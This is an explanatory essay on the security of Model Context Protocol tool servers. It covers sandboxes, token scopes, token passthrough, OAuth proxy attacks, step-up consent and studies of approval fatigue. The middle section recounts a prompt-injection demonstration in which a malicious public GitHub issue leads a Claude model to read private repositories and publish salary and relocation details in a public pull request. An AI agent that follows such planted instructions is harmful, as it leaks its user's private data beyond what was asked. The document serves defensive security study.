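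During one test, Claude opened a folder, then compared it with the server's list of allowed directories and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

The advisories, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), tell users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1, which fixes both flaws.

### Limits outside the server

The patched checks still run inside the server, so an attacker who can run code in that process can bypass them. An operating-system sandbox enforces limits from outside the process. The system starts the server with a list of what it may read, write and connect to, and the kernel enforces that list whatever the server does. A mistake in the server's path handling therefore doesn't give it access to anything else. The limits also apply to any program the server starts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every command starts in the sandbox and every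 descendant process stays there.

If Maya's file server had run in a sandbox that hid the rest of her home folder, neither flaw would have exposed her other files. A sandbox that restricted only writing would have protected them from changes but left them readable. The server's own check is still useful because it works on any operating system and can apply rules that are awkward to set at the kernel level, such as allowing files to be created but not renamed.

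Current coding agents use sandboxes mainly for the shell commands that the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex commands by default have no network access and can write only in the active workspace, and Codex asks the user before exceeding either limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox with similar defaults. Both products use Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic says both limits are needed because a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys without the network limit, and could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access without the file limit.

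Claude Code originally asked users for permission before each write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the sandbox later reduced their number by 84%, according to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026). The approval rate is weak evidence that people had stopped reading the prompts, because most requests from a well-behaved agent deserve approval. Having fewer prompts is mostly more convenient. It improves safety only if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which neither figure measures.

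Local MCP servers often run outside these sandboxes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set moments) run directly on the user's machine. To confine those as well, Anthropic advises users to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that is still a research preview. Docker's *MCP gateway* also warns that local servers run on the host, outside the agent's sandbox, and can access the host's files and network. Microsoft's editor VS Code can sandbox individual local servers on macOS and Linux, but Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* describes this as a setting the user turns on. MCP's own guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers with minimal privileges and let users grant access to particular directories.

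So Maya's assistant could run its shell commands in a tight sandbox while the file server running alongside it has full access to her account.

Sandboxes also have to protect the agent's settings. If a sandboxed session can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox program blocks writes to the riskiest of these files, but users have to deny access to the others themselves.

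A sandbox also cannot limit what a key gives access to on a remote server. If its rules allow connections to GitHub, where many developers keep their code, they normally allow requests for every repository there, because the rules name only the site and encryption hides the rest of the request. Only the key's own permissions then limit what the agent can do on GitHub.

### A public issue and private repositories

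To run GitHub's MCP server locally, a developer creates a personal access token and puts it in a configuration file. The client then passes the token to the server as an environment variable, as GitHub's July 2025 instructions show. The older, "classic" tokens have broad scopes. The `repo` scope covers every public or private repository that the user can access, and a later version of GitHub's installation guide lists it under "minimum scopes". The same guide recommends separate tokens for separate projects, but a user's classic tokens with the `repo` scope all give access to the same repositories.

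Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated an attack on this arrangement. Two researchers at the company, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up an account with a small Pacman game in a public repository and personal projects in several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) on a public repository. In theirs, the researchers complained that the game's author was too little known and asked for a text about the author, with material from all of the author's repositories.

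They then used the Claude desktop app to ask Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the issue, fetched the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposed change that anybody could see. The pull request contained the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The researchers ran the attack on their own demonstration account and give no success rate. One run with a model from May 2025 is little evidence of how often a current model would do the same. It does show that the attack needs no broken component, since GitHub's server worked as designed and the token allowed every request. Invariant Labs describes the problem as architectural and argues that GitHub alone cannot patch it. By default, the desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent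 at the first private repository. However, the researchers note that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

This was another case of the confused deputy problem. The person who filed the issue could only write on a public page, while the agent could read the private repositories and publish their contents. Willison (2025) points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone provided everything the attack needed: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

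### Forty tools for a two-tool job

Most of the agent's authority had nothing to do with the user's request. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) calculate that a classic token with the `repo` scope gives access through GitHub's server to roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, on any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools in that repository. The user in their example has 50 repositories, which makes roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, when the task needs two. The total is rough because some tools don't act on a repository. The tool counts come from an August 2026 version of the server, so the server in the 2025 demonstration will have had a somewhat different set.

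GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and kinds of access. If the user in the demonstration had made one that allowed only reading the public repository, the agent would still have read the malicious issue and might still have tried to follow its instructions. But GitHub would have refused the agent's first request for a private repository, whatever the model or the MCP server did. It would also have refused the pull request, since the token did not allow writing.

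Either refusal would have kept the private data off GitHub's public pages, but the first protects more. A token that could read everything but write nothing would still have let the private text into the model's context, and another tool, such as one that sends email, could then have leaked it.

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, which requires it to write code, and then makes a request about a different repository. Because the key is fixed in a configuration file, the user has to create another token on GitHub's site each time, paste it in and restart the desktop app, which loads its configuration only at start-up. The server can't request an extra permission during a task, although later versions of MCP allow this over HTTP. After a few rounds of this, a token that gives access to everything looks more convenient. People also gave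 automated jobs too much access before agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

Widening a token between requests is risky as well as inconvenient. If the agent has just summarised an issue written by a stranger, that text is still in its context when the user grants write access for the build. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that clearing the context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

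An app registered with GitHub can obtain a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues scoped credentials for use inside it. These methods spare users from copying and pasting tokens, but a person or program still has to determine which repository the task needs and whether it needs write access.

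Invariant Labs proposes limiting each session to one repository, a cruder rule that needs no such judgement. A monitor blocks any tool call that names a different repository from the earlier calls. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop a developer from copying a fix from one project to another. The rule is rigid, although Invariant Labs, which sells the product that enforces it, calls token permissions too rigid for agents.

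GitHub later added controls to the server itself. Since December 2025, users have been able to choose individual tools, which can cut the 40 tools to two, but the token keeps its full scope. In January 2026, the server began hiding tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit (GitHub, 2026). This shortens the list of tools given to the model but doesn't reduce the token's authority, since calls to the hidden tools would have failed anyway.

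In a public repository, a third control, lockdown mode, shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code. According to GitHub (2025), a request to read anyone else's issue returns an error. Lockdown mode would have kept the malicious issue from the model, but it also blocks genuine bug reports from the public, so a maintainer who wants a summary of those has to leave it off.

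## Token passthrough and the rule against it, March to June 2025

A remote tool server with many users has to tell them apart, which a single key in a settings file can't do. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addressed this with an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. Under this revision, the client dropped everything after the domain in the MCP server's address and looked there for the login, token and registration endpoints. For a server at `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp`, it looked for them at `https://api.example.com`.

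The text allowed a separate authorization server, but its worked example assumed that the MCP server was also the authorization server, and the discovery rule required the two to share a domain. *The New MCP Authorization Specification*, a den.dev post by a contributor to the protocol, says that in practice developers would have had to write their own authorization server. An earlier den.dev post, *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, notes that most developers are not security experts and only want to expose an API.

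An MCP server that wrapped an existing service could also act as a client of that service. In this optional flow, the server sent the user to the service's login page, received a token for the service and kept it. It then issued its own token to the MCP client. The developer had to track which tokens corresponded, check that the service's token was still valid before accepting the MCP server's token, and handle expiry and renewal.

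Forwarding takes much less work. A developer whose API already accepts users' tokens can write a tool like this:

```python
def read_file(request, path):
    token = request.headers["Authorization"]
    return storage_api.get(path, headers={"Authorization": token})
```

The API receives Maya's own token, applies her permissions and logs her name. The server stores no credentials, and the developer writes no OAuth code. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, by the developers of rmcp-openapi-server, a program that turns existing web APIs into MCP tools, describes a server that works this way. The March text told servers to validate tokens, but it had no explicit rule about audiences and did not forbid forwarding.

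In April, Parecki (2025) objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* to any design in which one token works at both the MCP server and the service's ordinary API. Parecki, who works on identity standards at the login company Okta, also argued that a separate authorization server does not have to be a large project. PayPal had built one for its MCP server that had no login pages and redirected users to PayPal's existing login. The extra step made no difference to the MCP client.

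### Two faults in one design

Token passthrough combines two mistakes that can also occur separately.

One mistake is failing to check a token's audience. Suppose the document server accepts any valid token from the company's authorization server, and Maya also uses a tool server that books meeting rooms. The booking server's operator can use the token she presented there to read her files on the document server. This works even if the document server never forwards tokens.

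The other mistake is forwarding the token unchanged. The document server might correctly check that Maya's token names it as the audience, then send the same token to the storage API. This works only if the storage API accepts tokens meant for the document server. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that the downstream API may trust such a token as if it came from the MCP server, or as if another service had already validated it.

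The three lines of code above make both mistakes.

### From the document server to payroll

For forwarding to work, the document server and the storage API must both accept the same token. A company can arrange this by giving every token one broad audience. The relevant fields of Maya's token would then be:

```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "company-apis",
  "client_id": "desktop-assistant",
  "scope": "read"
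}
```

An attacker who has taken over the document server can use this token at the payroll API:

1. Maya asks for her summary, and the assistant presents the token to the document server.
2. The attacker's code copies the token from the request header.
3. The server forwards the token to the storage API as usual. Maya gets her summary and notices nothing.
4. The attacker sends the copy to the payroll API and asks for Maya's payslips. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired, `company-apis` includes payroll, and the scope allows reading. The payroll API returns the payslips.

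Maya's token gives access only to what she can see in payroll. But the document server receives a token from every employee who uses it. When someone in the payroll department asks for a summary, the attacker gets a token that may give access to everyone's salary records.

With separate tokens, the document server would handle two tokens for Maya, one with the audience `document-server` and one with the audience `storage-api`. The payroll API would reject both. The attacker could still read Maya's 4,000 files through the storage API, because the document server needs that access to work.

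A ban on forwarding tokens will not stop an attacker who controls a server from forwarding them, but it lets the company issue tokens that are less useful to the attacker. While honest servers forward tokens, the company has to issue tokens that several services accept. Once those servers stop, the company can issue each token for a single service, and the payroll API can reject every token meant for another service.

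### Rate limits, logs and stolen tokens

With forwarding, the assistant also holds a token that the storage API accepts directly. The document server might limit each user to 100 files an hour and refuse to return files marked confidential. A misled assistant with another way to send web requests, or a thief with a copy of the token, can bypass the document server and both restrictions. The Model Context Protocol's guidance names rate limiting, request validation and traffic monitoring as controls that can fail this way.

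The logs become misleading too. The forwarded token contains the client identifier `desktop-assistant`, so the storage API may record the assistant as the caller when the request came from the document server. If the company later investigates the break-in, it may find no requests from the document server in the storage log. The document server's own log may not identify the client either, because the token may be in a format that only the storage API can read.

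A server that forwards tokens without checking them can also give thieves access to a company's internal APIs. Many companies accept calls to these APIs only from their own network, so a thief outside it cannot use a stolen storage token directly. But the thief can send the token to an internet-facing document server, which forwards it from inside the network and returns the files. The Model Context Protocol's first draft of this warning described a user who might "craft a token with elevated privileges". The current text describes someone with a stolen token, which is more realistic because a token's signature prevents forgery.

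### The June 2025 revision

The next revision, dated 18 June 2025, classifies MCP servers as resource servers, which check tokens but leave issuing them to an authorization server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Each protected server now had to publish a short document naming its authorization server, as Parecki had proposed, so the two no longer needed to share a domain.

Clients had to name the server they wanted a token for, using the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707. localden (2025), in *[RFC] Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, a proposal that the maintainers later split into smaller changes, gives an example of the attack this should prevent. A user connects to Google's MCP server and to an unofficial Spotify server with a malicious operator. The Spotify server refuses a request and tells the client to log in at Google with permission to read Drive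 files. A client that complied would fetch a Google Drive token and send it to the malicious server.

If the client also sends the Spotify server's address as the `resource`, Google's authorization server can detect the mismatch and refuse the request. The malicious server cannot substitute a different address, because the client takes the address from its own connection. The same check helps against a lookalike server that copies a genuine server's login details. If the user is fooled and consents, the token names the lookalike, and the genuine server will reject it.

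All of this depends on the authorization server. Reviewers of the proposal pointed out that many authorization servers ignored the parameter and issued a token anyway, and that clients had no standard way to tell which ones did. One reviewer suggested that clients use only authorization servers on the MCP server's own domain by default. Another replied that this would exclude outside identity providers such as Okta. The June revision required clients to send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it. *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, calls this only a "best-effort" mitigation.

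The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) placed a stricter duty on MCP servers, which had to verify that each token was issued for them and were forbidden to "accept or transit any other tokens". If an authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter and leaves the MCP server's name out of the token, the MCP server must reject the token unless it can confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient. If it can't, somebody has to configure the authorization server to issue tokens for that particular MCP server.

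The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, keeps the ban on forwarding tokens: the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". The ban has no exception for a server and an API owned by the same company, or for a token that names both as audiences.

### Where the second token comes from

The current text says that a server calling another API "may act as an OAuth client" there, with a separate token from that API's authorization server. It does not require the server to get this token through RFC 8693. The document server has several ways to avoid passthrough:

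| Credential for the storage API | Whose identity the API receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token from an exchange | Maya's, and the document server's if the token names an actor | The authorization server must support exchange |
| Token from a separate consent by Maya | Maya's | Maya consents twice, and the server has to keep tokens for each user |
| Token the server obtains as itself | The document server's | The API cannot apply Maya's permissions |
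| Static key | That of the account the key belongs to | The same, and the key may never expire |

The third method is known in OAuth as client credentials, and Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* presents it as the alternative to token exchange. A separate consent is the usual choice when the API belongs to an outside company that has no reason to configure its authorization server to trust tokens from Maya's employer.

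These methods give an attacker who takes over the document server very different amounts of access. With token exchange, the attacker can act for people whose unexpired tokens are on the server or arrive during the break-in. With separate consents, the attacker may find a refresh token for everyone who ever connected, including people who have not used the server for weeks. A static key to the whole company's storage gives the attacker far more than a forwarded token from Maya would. A company can therefore comply with the ban and still give an attacker more access to the storage API than token passthrough would.

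*OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) says this gap has left companies to improvise, and mentions an open request on the protocol's GitHub page for explicit support for token exchange.

### One client ID for every assistant

A server that gets its own token from an outside service needs a client ID there, which can give attackers another way in. Any assistant might want to connect to an MCP server, so MCP relied on dynamic registration, in which an unknown client registers itself and immediately receives an ID. Few existing services allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization server endpoints tested supported it.

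Many developers worked around the problem with a proxy. The document server's developer registers it once with the provider, under a fixed ID such as `mcp-proxy`, and lets assistants register with the document server instead. To the provider, all of these assistants look like one client. The attack then goes like this:

1. Maya connects her assistant and consents on the provider's page. The provider sets a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved `mcp-proxy`.
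2. An attacker registers a program with the document server and gives a return address on the attacker's own site.
3. The attacker sends Maya a link that starts a login for this program, and she clicks it.
4. The document server redirects her browser to the provider under the ID `mcp-proxy`. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The document server sends an authorization code for Maya's account to the attacker's return address.
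6. The attacker redeems the code for a token and reads Maya's files through the document server.

Audience checks do not help here, because the attacker's token was issued for the document server. The document server is another confused deputy, because Maya gave it permission to use her files and it uses that permission for a program she never approved.

The remedy is to require the user's consent for each client. Before redirecting Maya to the provider, the document server must check whether she has approved the program requesting access. If she hasn't, it must show her a page with the program's name, the permissions it requests and the return address. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described the attack in June, and that month's revision required proxies with a fixed ID to obtain this consent for every dynamically registered client.

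A consent page alone may not stop the attack. The attacker can start a login, approve the consent page in their own browser, stop at the redirect to the provider and send Maya the redirect's address. When she opens it, she goes straight to the provider and never sees the document server's consent page. Obsidian Security found this flaw in the payment company Square's MCP server, where one click could give an attacker access to a merchant's transaction history and bank account details. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026) reports the same flaw in FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, whose developers fixed it in version 3.2.0.

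To prevent this, the server sets a cookie in the browser that approved the page and ties it to a random value in the login request. When a browser comes back from the provider, the server checks that the cookie and the value match. Maya's browser would have no matching cookie, so the server would refuse to issue the code. An attacker who controls another site under the same domain might be able to plant the cookie, so the current guidance also requires the cookie's name to start with `__Host-`, which makes browsers reject it if it is set from a subdomain.

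One MCP server, which Obsidian Security does not name, lacked a consent check and also passed tokens through. The token an attacker could obtain contained the victim's username and access key, so the attacker could bypass the MCP server and call the backend API directly.

Obsidian Security says developers build these proxies partly because passthrough is banned and dynamic registration is lacking. The ban therefore carries its own security risk, since a developer who gives up forwarding may make a mistake in the more complicated login that replaces it.

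### The case for forwarding

Defenders of passthrough point out that forwarding a user's token is normal elsewhere. API gateways, which sit in front of a company's services, commonly check a token's issuer, audience and expiry before forwarding it. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) calls this "validated passthrough" and argues that the checks provide the security. On this view, the ban pushes developers towards static keys, which the official servers for GitHub, Grafana and Stripe all take at start-up.

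Those servers are weak evidence because the configurations peteski22 shows are for local use, where servers normally take such credentials. The general worry about static keys is still sound.

Validated passthrough would also stop the payroll attack. In peteski22's sample code, the server requires a token whose audience is the downstream API. In Maya's case that audience would be `storage-api`, so a payroll API that checks audiences would refuse the token. Validated passthrough still breaks the MCP rule, because the document server accepts a token issued for another service.

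If one company owns both the server and the API, and the server has no rate limits or filters to bypass, the remaining harm is fairly small. The company can add a header that identifies the document server in its logs. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a "pure proxy" may need security controls later, and separate token audiences make those easier to add. That is a reason to plan ahead, but it does not make the current proxy dangerous.

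Parecki's article suggests a better reason to separate the tokens even when one company owns both the MCP server and the API. Companies are reluctant to let unknown programs register for their production APIs. If MCP tokens work only at the MCP server, the company can open registration there without giving those programs access to the ordinary API, which may offer many operations that the MCP server does not.

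Forwarding also doesn't work with sender-constrained tokens, so a company that forwards tokens has to keep using bearer tokens. A sender-constrained token requires a secret key, which Maya's assistant would hold but the document server would not, so the storage API would reject the forwarded token. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough*, the documentation for a gateway that offers forwarding, lists this as an unavoidable limit.

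peteski22 asks why anyone would trust a server with a user's data but not with the user's token. The answer is that the two expose different amounts. To summarise the project folder, the document server handles 30 files. With a token for the storage API, it can fetch another 3,970 that Maya never asked about. This is also an objection to token exchange, unless the new token is narrower than the old one.

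Apollo GraphQL, which makes software for querying APIs, changed its position under pressure from users. In the forum thread *Any roadmap to support authorization headers soon?*, its team at first refused to support passthrough, citing the MCP guidance. Customers explained that their APIs relied on the user's token, and one published a modified version of the server that forwarded it. Apollo's server now forwards validated tokens by default. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* acknowledges the confused deputy risk, explains how to turn forwarding off, and promises token exchange or a separate login in a later release.

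Until then, Apollo recommends tokens whose audiences cover both the MCP server and the API behind it. LiteLLM instead recommends token exchange for anyone who would have to widen a token's audience to make forwarding work. For two services under one owner, the difference in risk is modest, because an attacker who takes over the proxy can reach the API anyway, but it grows with each service added to the shared audience.

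A single owner can sometimes avoid the question of token passthrough by building the MCP server into the API gateway, as Apollo's competitor Grafbase did. A contributor to the same forum thread explains that the gateway receives the token as the MCP server, so it has no separate downstream component to pass the token to.

The harder case is an API whose authorization server doesn't offer token exchange. The rmcp-openapi-server developers find a problem with each alternative. A shared service account hides which user is making a request, storing credentials for every user makes the server an attractive target, and a second login interrupts the work. They also object that most APIs don't support token exchange, although it mainly requires support from the authorization server. They propose keeping token forwarding as one of three settings, with a warning whenever someone turns it on.

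A provider of hosted MCP servers raised a related objection during the review of localden's proposal. If the server needs its own credential for each user, users have to store their API tokens with the hosting company, where a single break-in could expose them all. With forwarding, the tokens could stay on users' machines. localden replied that protecting an MCP server and giving it access to other APIs are separate problems. That is true, but it doesn't remove the risk of storing everyone's tokens in one place.

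peteski22 proposes that the client send a second token, meant for the downstream API, in its own field of the request. LiteLLM's gateway offers a similar arrangement, in which the caller presents one credential to the gateway and another for the server behind it. This keeps the audiences separate and avoids a central store of tokens. But since June 2025, MCP has forbidden clients to send a server any token that did not come from that server's own authorization server, so the proposal would require a change to the protocol.

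Without such a change, a separate consent is usually the best option while a user is present, because the API can still apply that user's permissions. As peteski22 points out, scheduled jobs cannot open a browser to ask for consent. But if a job acts for no particular user, the API doesn't need a user's identity, so the server can use its own credential, restricted to the files the job needs.

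## Requesting permissions in steps, November 2025 to July 2026

Audience checks stop the payroll API from accepting a token meant for the document server, but they do not limit what the token can do at the document server. If Maya's token carries `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:delete`, a thief with a copy can erase her files there. Narrower scopes reduce this risk, which the ban on token passthrough doesn't address.

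The November 2025 revision of MCP added rules for choosing scopes, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists "incremental scope consent" among the revision's major changes. The client starts with few scopes and requests more when a server refuses a call because the client lacks the scopes it needs, which is called step-up authorization. The July 2026 revision kept this design but made the client, rather than the server, keep track of earlier scopes.

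### A read, then a write

Suppose the document server has separate scopes for reading, writing and deleting files. Maya asks for her summary, and the assistant's client sends its first request without a token. The server refuses and names the scope that the request needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="ADDRESS-OF-METADATA",
                         scope="files:read"
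```

The client uses the metadata address to fetch the short document that identifies the authorization server. It requests only `files:read` from that server, Maya consents, and the client receives a token with that scope and the document server as its audience. The assistant reads the folder and writes the summary.

Maya then notices a wrong date in the project plan and asks the assistant to correct it. The client sends the write call with the same token. A 401 means that a token is missing, invalid or expired, and this one is none of those, so the server answers with a 403:

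```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
                         error="insufficient_scope",
                         resource_metadata="ADDRESS-OF-METADATA"
```

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the client then continues like this:

1. It reads the missing scope, `files:write`, from the header.
2. It adds this to the scopes it requested earlier, which gives `files:read files:write`.
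3. It opens the browser with a new authorization request for both scopes. Maya consents, and the client redeems the new code for a new token.
4. It sends the write call again with the new token.

If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client should treat the failure as permanent. The server should name every scope the operation needs in one response. Moving a file might require both writing and deleting, and if the server named these scopes one at a time, Maya would have to go through the consent page twice.

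To change the file, the document server also needs its own credential for writing at the storage API.

Until Maya consented a second time, a hidden instruction in one of the 30 files could not have changed anything through this server. The server would have refused the write, and Maya would have seen a request for write permission even though she only wanted a summary.

Developers still have to decide which tool needs which scope. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) noted in February that the specification gave no guidance on defining and managing scopes for individual tools. It also pointed out that a server that starts streaming its answer as soon as a call arrives has already sent a success status, and can't change it to a 403 if a scope turns out to be missing while the tool is running. The scope check therefore has to come before the tool runs.

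Some clients lagged too. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a client that displayed the error but gave the user no way to consent to the missing scope without logging out.

### When the server names no scope

The scope in the 401 response is only a recommendation. If the server leaves it out, the client requests every scope listed in the `scopes_supported` field of the server's metadata. If that field is also missing, the client sends no scope and leaves the choice to the authorization server.

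Suppose the document server advertises scopes for reading, writing, deleting and sharing files, but gives no hint about which to request. Maya asks for a summary, and the consent page lists all four permissions. If she accepts and has all four rights over the 4,000 files she can open, the token allows 16,000 pairs of operation and resource, of which the summary needs 30.

The Model Context Protocol justifies this fallback on the grounds that its clients are general-purpose. A client that has just connected to a server cannot determine whether a scope called `project:sync` is harmless, or whether the tools work without it. It therefore requests all the listed scopes and leaves the decision to the user and the authorization server, which also means fewer prompts later. But Maya probably doesn't know what `project:sync` allows either, and some consent pages only let her accept or decline the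 whole list.

The fallback would be fairly harmless if servers listed only the scopes needed for basic functionality in `scopes_supported`, as intended. But the field's name suggests a complete list, and the Model Context Protocol's security guidance includes publishing every possible scope among the common mistakes. In the guidance's example attack, a server advertises `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`, the client requests them all, and an attacker finds the resulting token in a log. Revoking such a token disrupts every task that depends on it. An excessive list can also lead users to abandon the consent page.

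A developer can prevent this by naming `files:read` in the 401 response. The rule's weakness is that a client that follows it still gets a token with too many permissions if the server doesn't name a narrow scope.

The guidance is also rather loose about which scopes a server may include in a 403 response. The server may add related scopes, and even scopes it expects the client to need soon, to reduce the number of prompts. But the guidance lists bundling unrelated privileges to reduce prompts as a mistake, so the server's developer has to judge what counts as related.

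### Why a token's scopes accumulate

The November revision recommended that a server's 403 response list the relevant scopes the client already had along with the new ones. Its example for a refused write listed `files:read files:write user:profile`. A client could request exactly that list without storing the scopes it already had.

This went wrong when a server named only the missing scope, as Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, found while building per-tool scopes at WunderGraph, a company that turns business APIs into MCP tools. Soormally tested the server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit:

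1. The client held `employees:read` and called a tool that changes an employee's record.
2. The server refused and named `employees:write`.
3. The client requested only `employees:write`, so its new token no longer included `employees:read`.
4. The next call that needed to read failed. The client requested only `employees:read`, and lost `employees:write` again.

The browser kept opening for consent in an endless loop.

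Either the client or the server could have prevented this. Soormally argued that the client should, because it tracks which scopes it has already requested, while the server defines which scopes each operation needs. A server that had to repeat earlier scopes would first need to inspect each client's token. The bearer token standard also defines the scope in a refusal as the one needed for the requested resource, not as a record of past requests. WunderGraph added a setting that repeats the old scopes for clients that still replace them with the new ones.

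The July revision gave the job to the client. This suits stateless servers, which don't remember earlier requests, and the same revision removed sessions from the protocol. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects the rule with long-running work, in which an agent may need more permissions as it learns more.

In symbols, let Sₙ be the set of scopes that the client requests at its nth authorization, and Cₙ the set that the server has just named. Then

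Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

This set can grow or stay the same, but it can't shrink. Suppose Maya gives her assistant four tasks in one day, that she may change and delete every file she can open, and that she consents each time:

| Task | Pairs the task needs | Scope added | Pairs the token allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the 30 project files | 30 | `files:read` | 4,000 |
| Correct a date in the plan | 2 | `files:write` | 8,000 |
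| Delete five old drafts | 5 | `files:delete` | 12,000 |
| Summarise ten files from a supplier | 10 | none | 12,000 |

The last task needs less access than the first, but the token is now three times as powerful. If one of the supplier's files contains an instruction to delete the project folder, the assistant can follow it without triggering a 403 error or a consent page. If Maya had started the day with that file, the server would have refused the deletion. The added permissions may remain even after the token expires, since a refresh token can renew all of them.

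A smaller problem is that the July text words the rule inconsistently. In one passage, the client combines the new scopes with those it previously *requested*, and in another, with those it was previously *granted*. If Maya declined `files:delete`, a client that followed the first passage would ask her for it again at the next step-up. The guidance does tell clients to remember recent refusals so they don't keep asking for denied scopes.

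A client could avoid carrying the full set of scopes by keeping several tokens and presenting the narrowest one that covers each call. It could also use its refresh token to get a read-only token before the fourth task, without involving Maya. Under the guidance, servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, but the July rules include no step in which a client gives up a scope.

Keeping narrower tokens would limit what a thief could do with a token copied during the fourth task. It would do little to stop a misled assistant from deleting something, because the client would pick the broader token once the model called the delete tool. To prevent that, a person or program has to determine that the fourth task involves no deleting.

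### How carefully people read permission requests

Step-up authorization relies on Maya reading the consent page. The best-known evidence on whether people read such requests comes from coding agents. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post gives the figure in a single sentence, without a sample size or time period, and argues that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

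A later experiment directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts, which an approval rate cannot show. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

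The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful at their own jobs. But the testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session, so low stakes alone do not explain the drop. Anthropic also had a product to promote, its auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

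People may read an OAuth consent page more carefully than these prompts because it opens in a browser and appears less often. Maya might see three in a day, while a programmer sees dozens of command prompts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people do push back more on some kinds of request than on others. Some of the plan rejections will have had nothing to do with safety, because a user may just prefer another approach.

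This creates a conflict within least privilege. A client that starts with very little access has to ask more often, and people may then read each request less carefully or look for ways to avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A server that bundles a few related scopes may therefore protect Maya better than one that asks for each separately, even though the resulting token is broader. In a company, an administrator can also consent in advance on employees' behalf.

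### Permission without a person present

A user has to approve the scope on a consent page but doesn't have to be present for the calls that follow. If Maya grants `files:delete` at nine o'clock and leaves for a meeting at noon, her assistant can still call the delete tool at half past twelve, and the server will carry out the call because the scope is sufficient.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) distinguishes this from a lack of permission. A permission lasts until it expires or somebody revokes it, whereas a login becomes weaker evidence over time that the user is still at the keyboard. The difference is larger for agents than for ordinary websites, because refresh tokens can keep an agent connected for days after the original login.

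OAuth has a separate standard for requesting a fresh login, RFC 9470. A server that follows it refuses the call with a 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, and can specify how recent the login must be (`max_age`) and how strong (`acr_values`). The client then sends the user to log in again. MCP has not adopted this standard. If an MCP server used the scope challenge instead, the agent would come back with more authority, when the server only needed to confirm that the user was present. WorkOS considers the omission a defensible way to keep the protocol simple, but thinks the gap is growing as agents take on more destructive work.

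An MCP server can pause a tool call and send the user to a web page. WorkOS, which sells login software, proposes using this page to collect a single-use approval tied to the user, a fresh login, and the exact operation with its arguments. If the approval weren't tied to the exact operation and arguments, an agent could get approval to delete an old draft and use it to delete the plan. The server must also check who opened the link, or one user could trick another into giving the approval.

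A fresh login would show that Maya is at her desk, but not that she has read what she is approving.

### Folders, recipients and amounts

Even the best choice of scopes can be too broad, because a scope is only a name. Maya's correction needed write access to one file, but `files:write` covered 4,000. The July revision lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the document server could request a narrower scope, such as `files:write:project`, if the authorization server recognised it. A company with 500 folders would need 1,500 of these scopes to cover reading, writing and deleting, and a scope for every recipient and every amount of money would be unmanageable.

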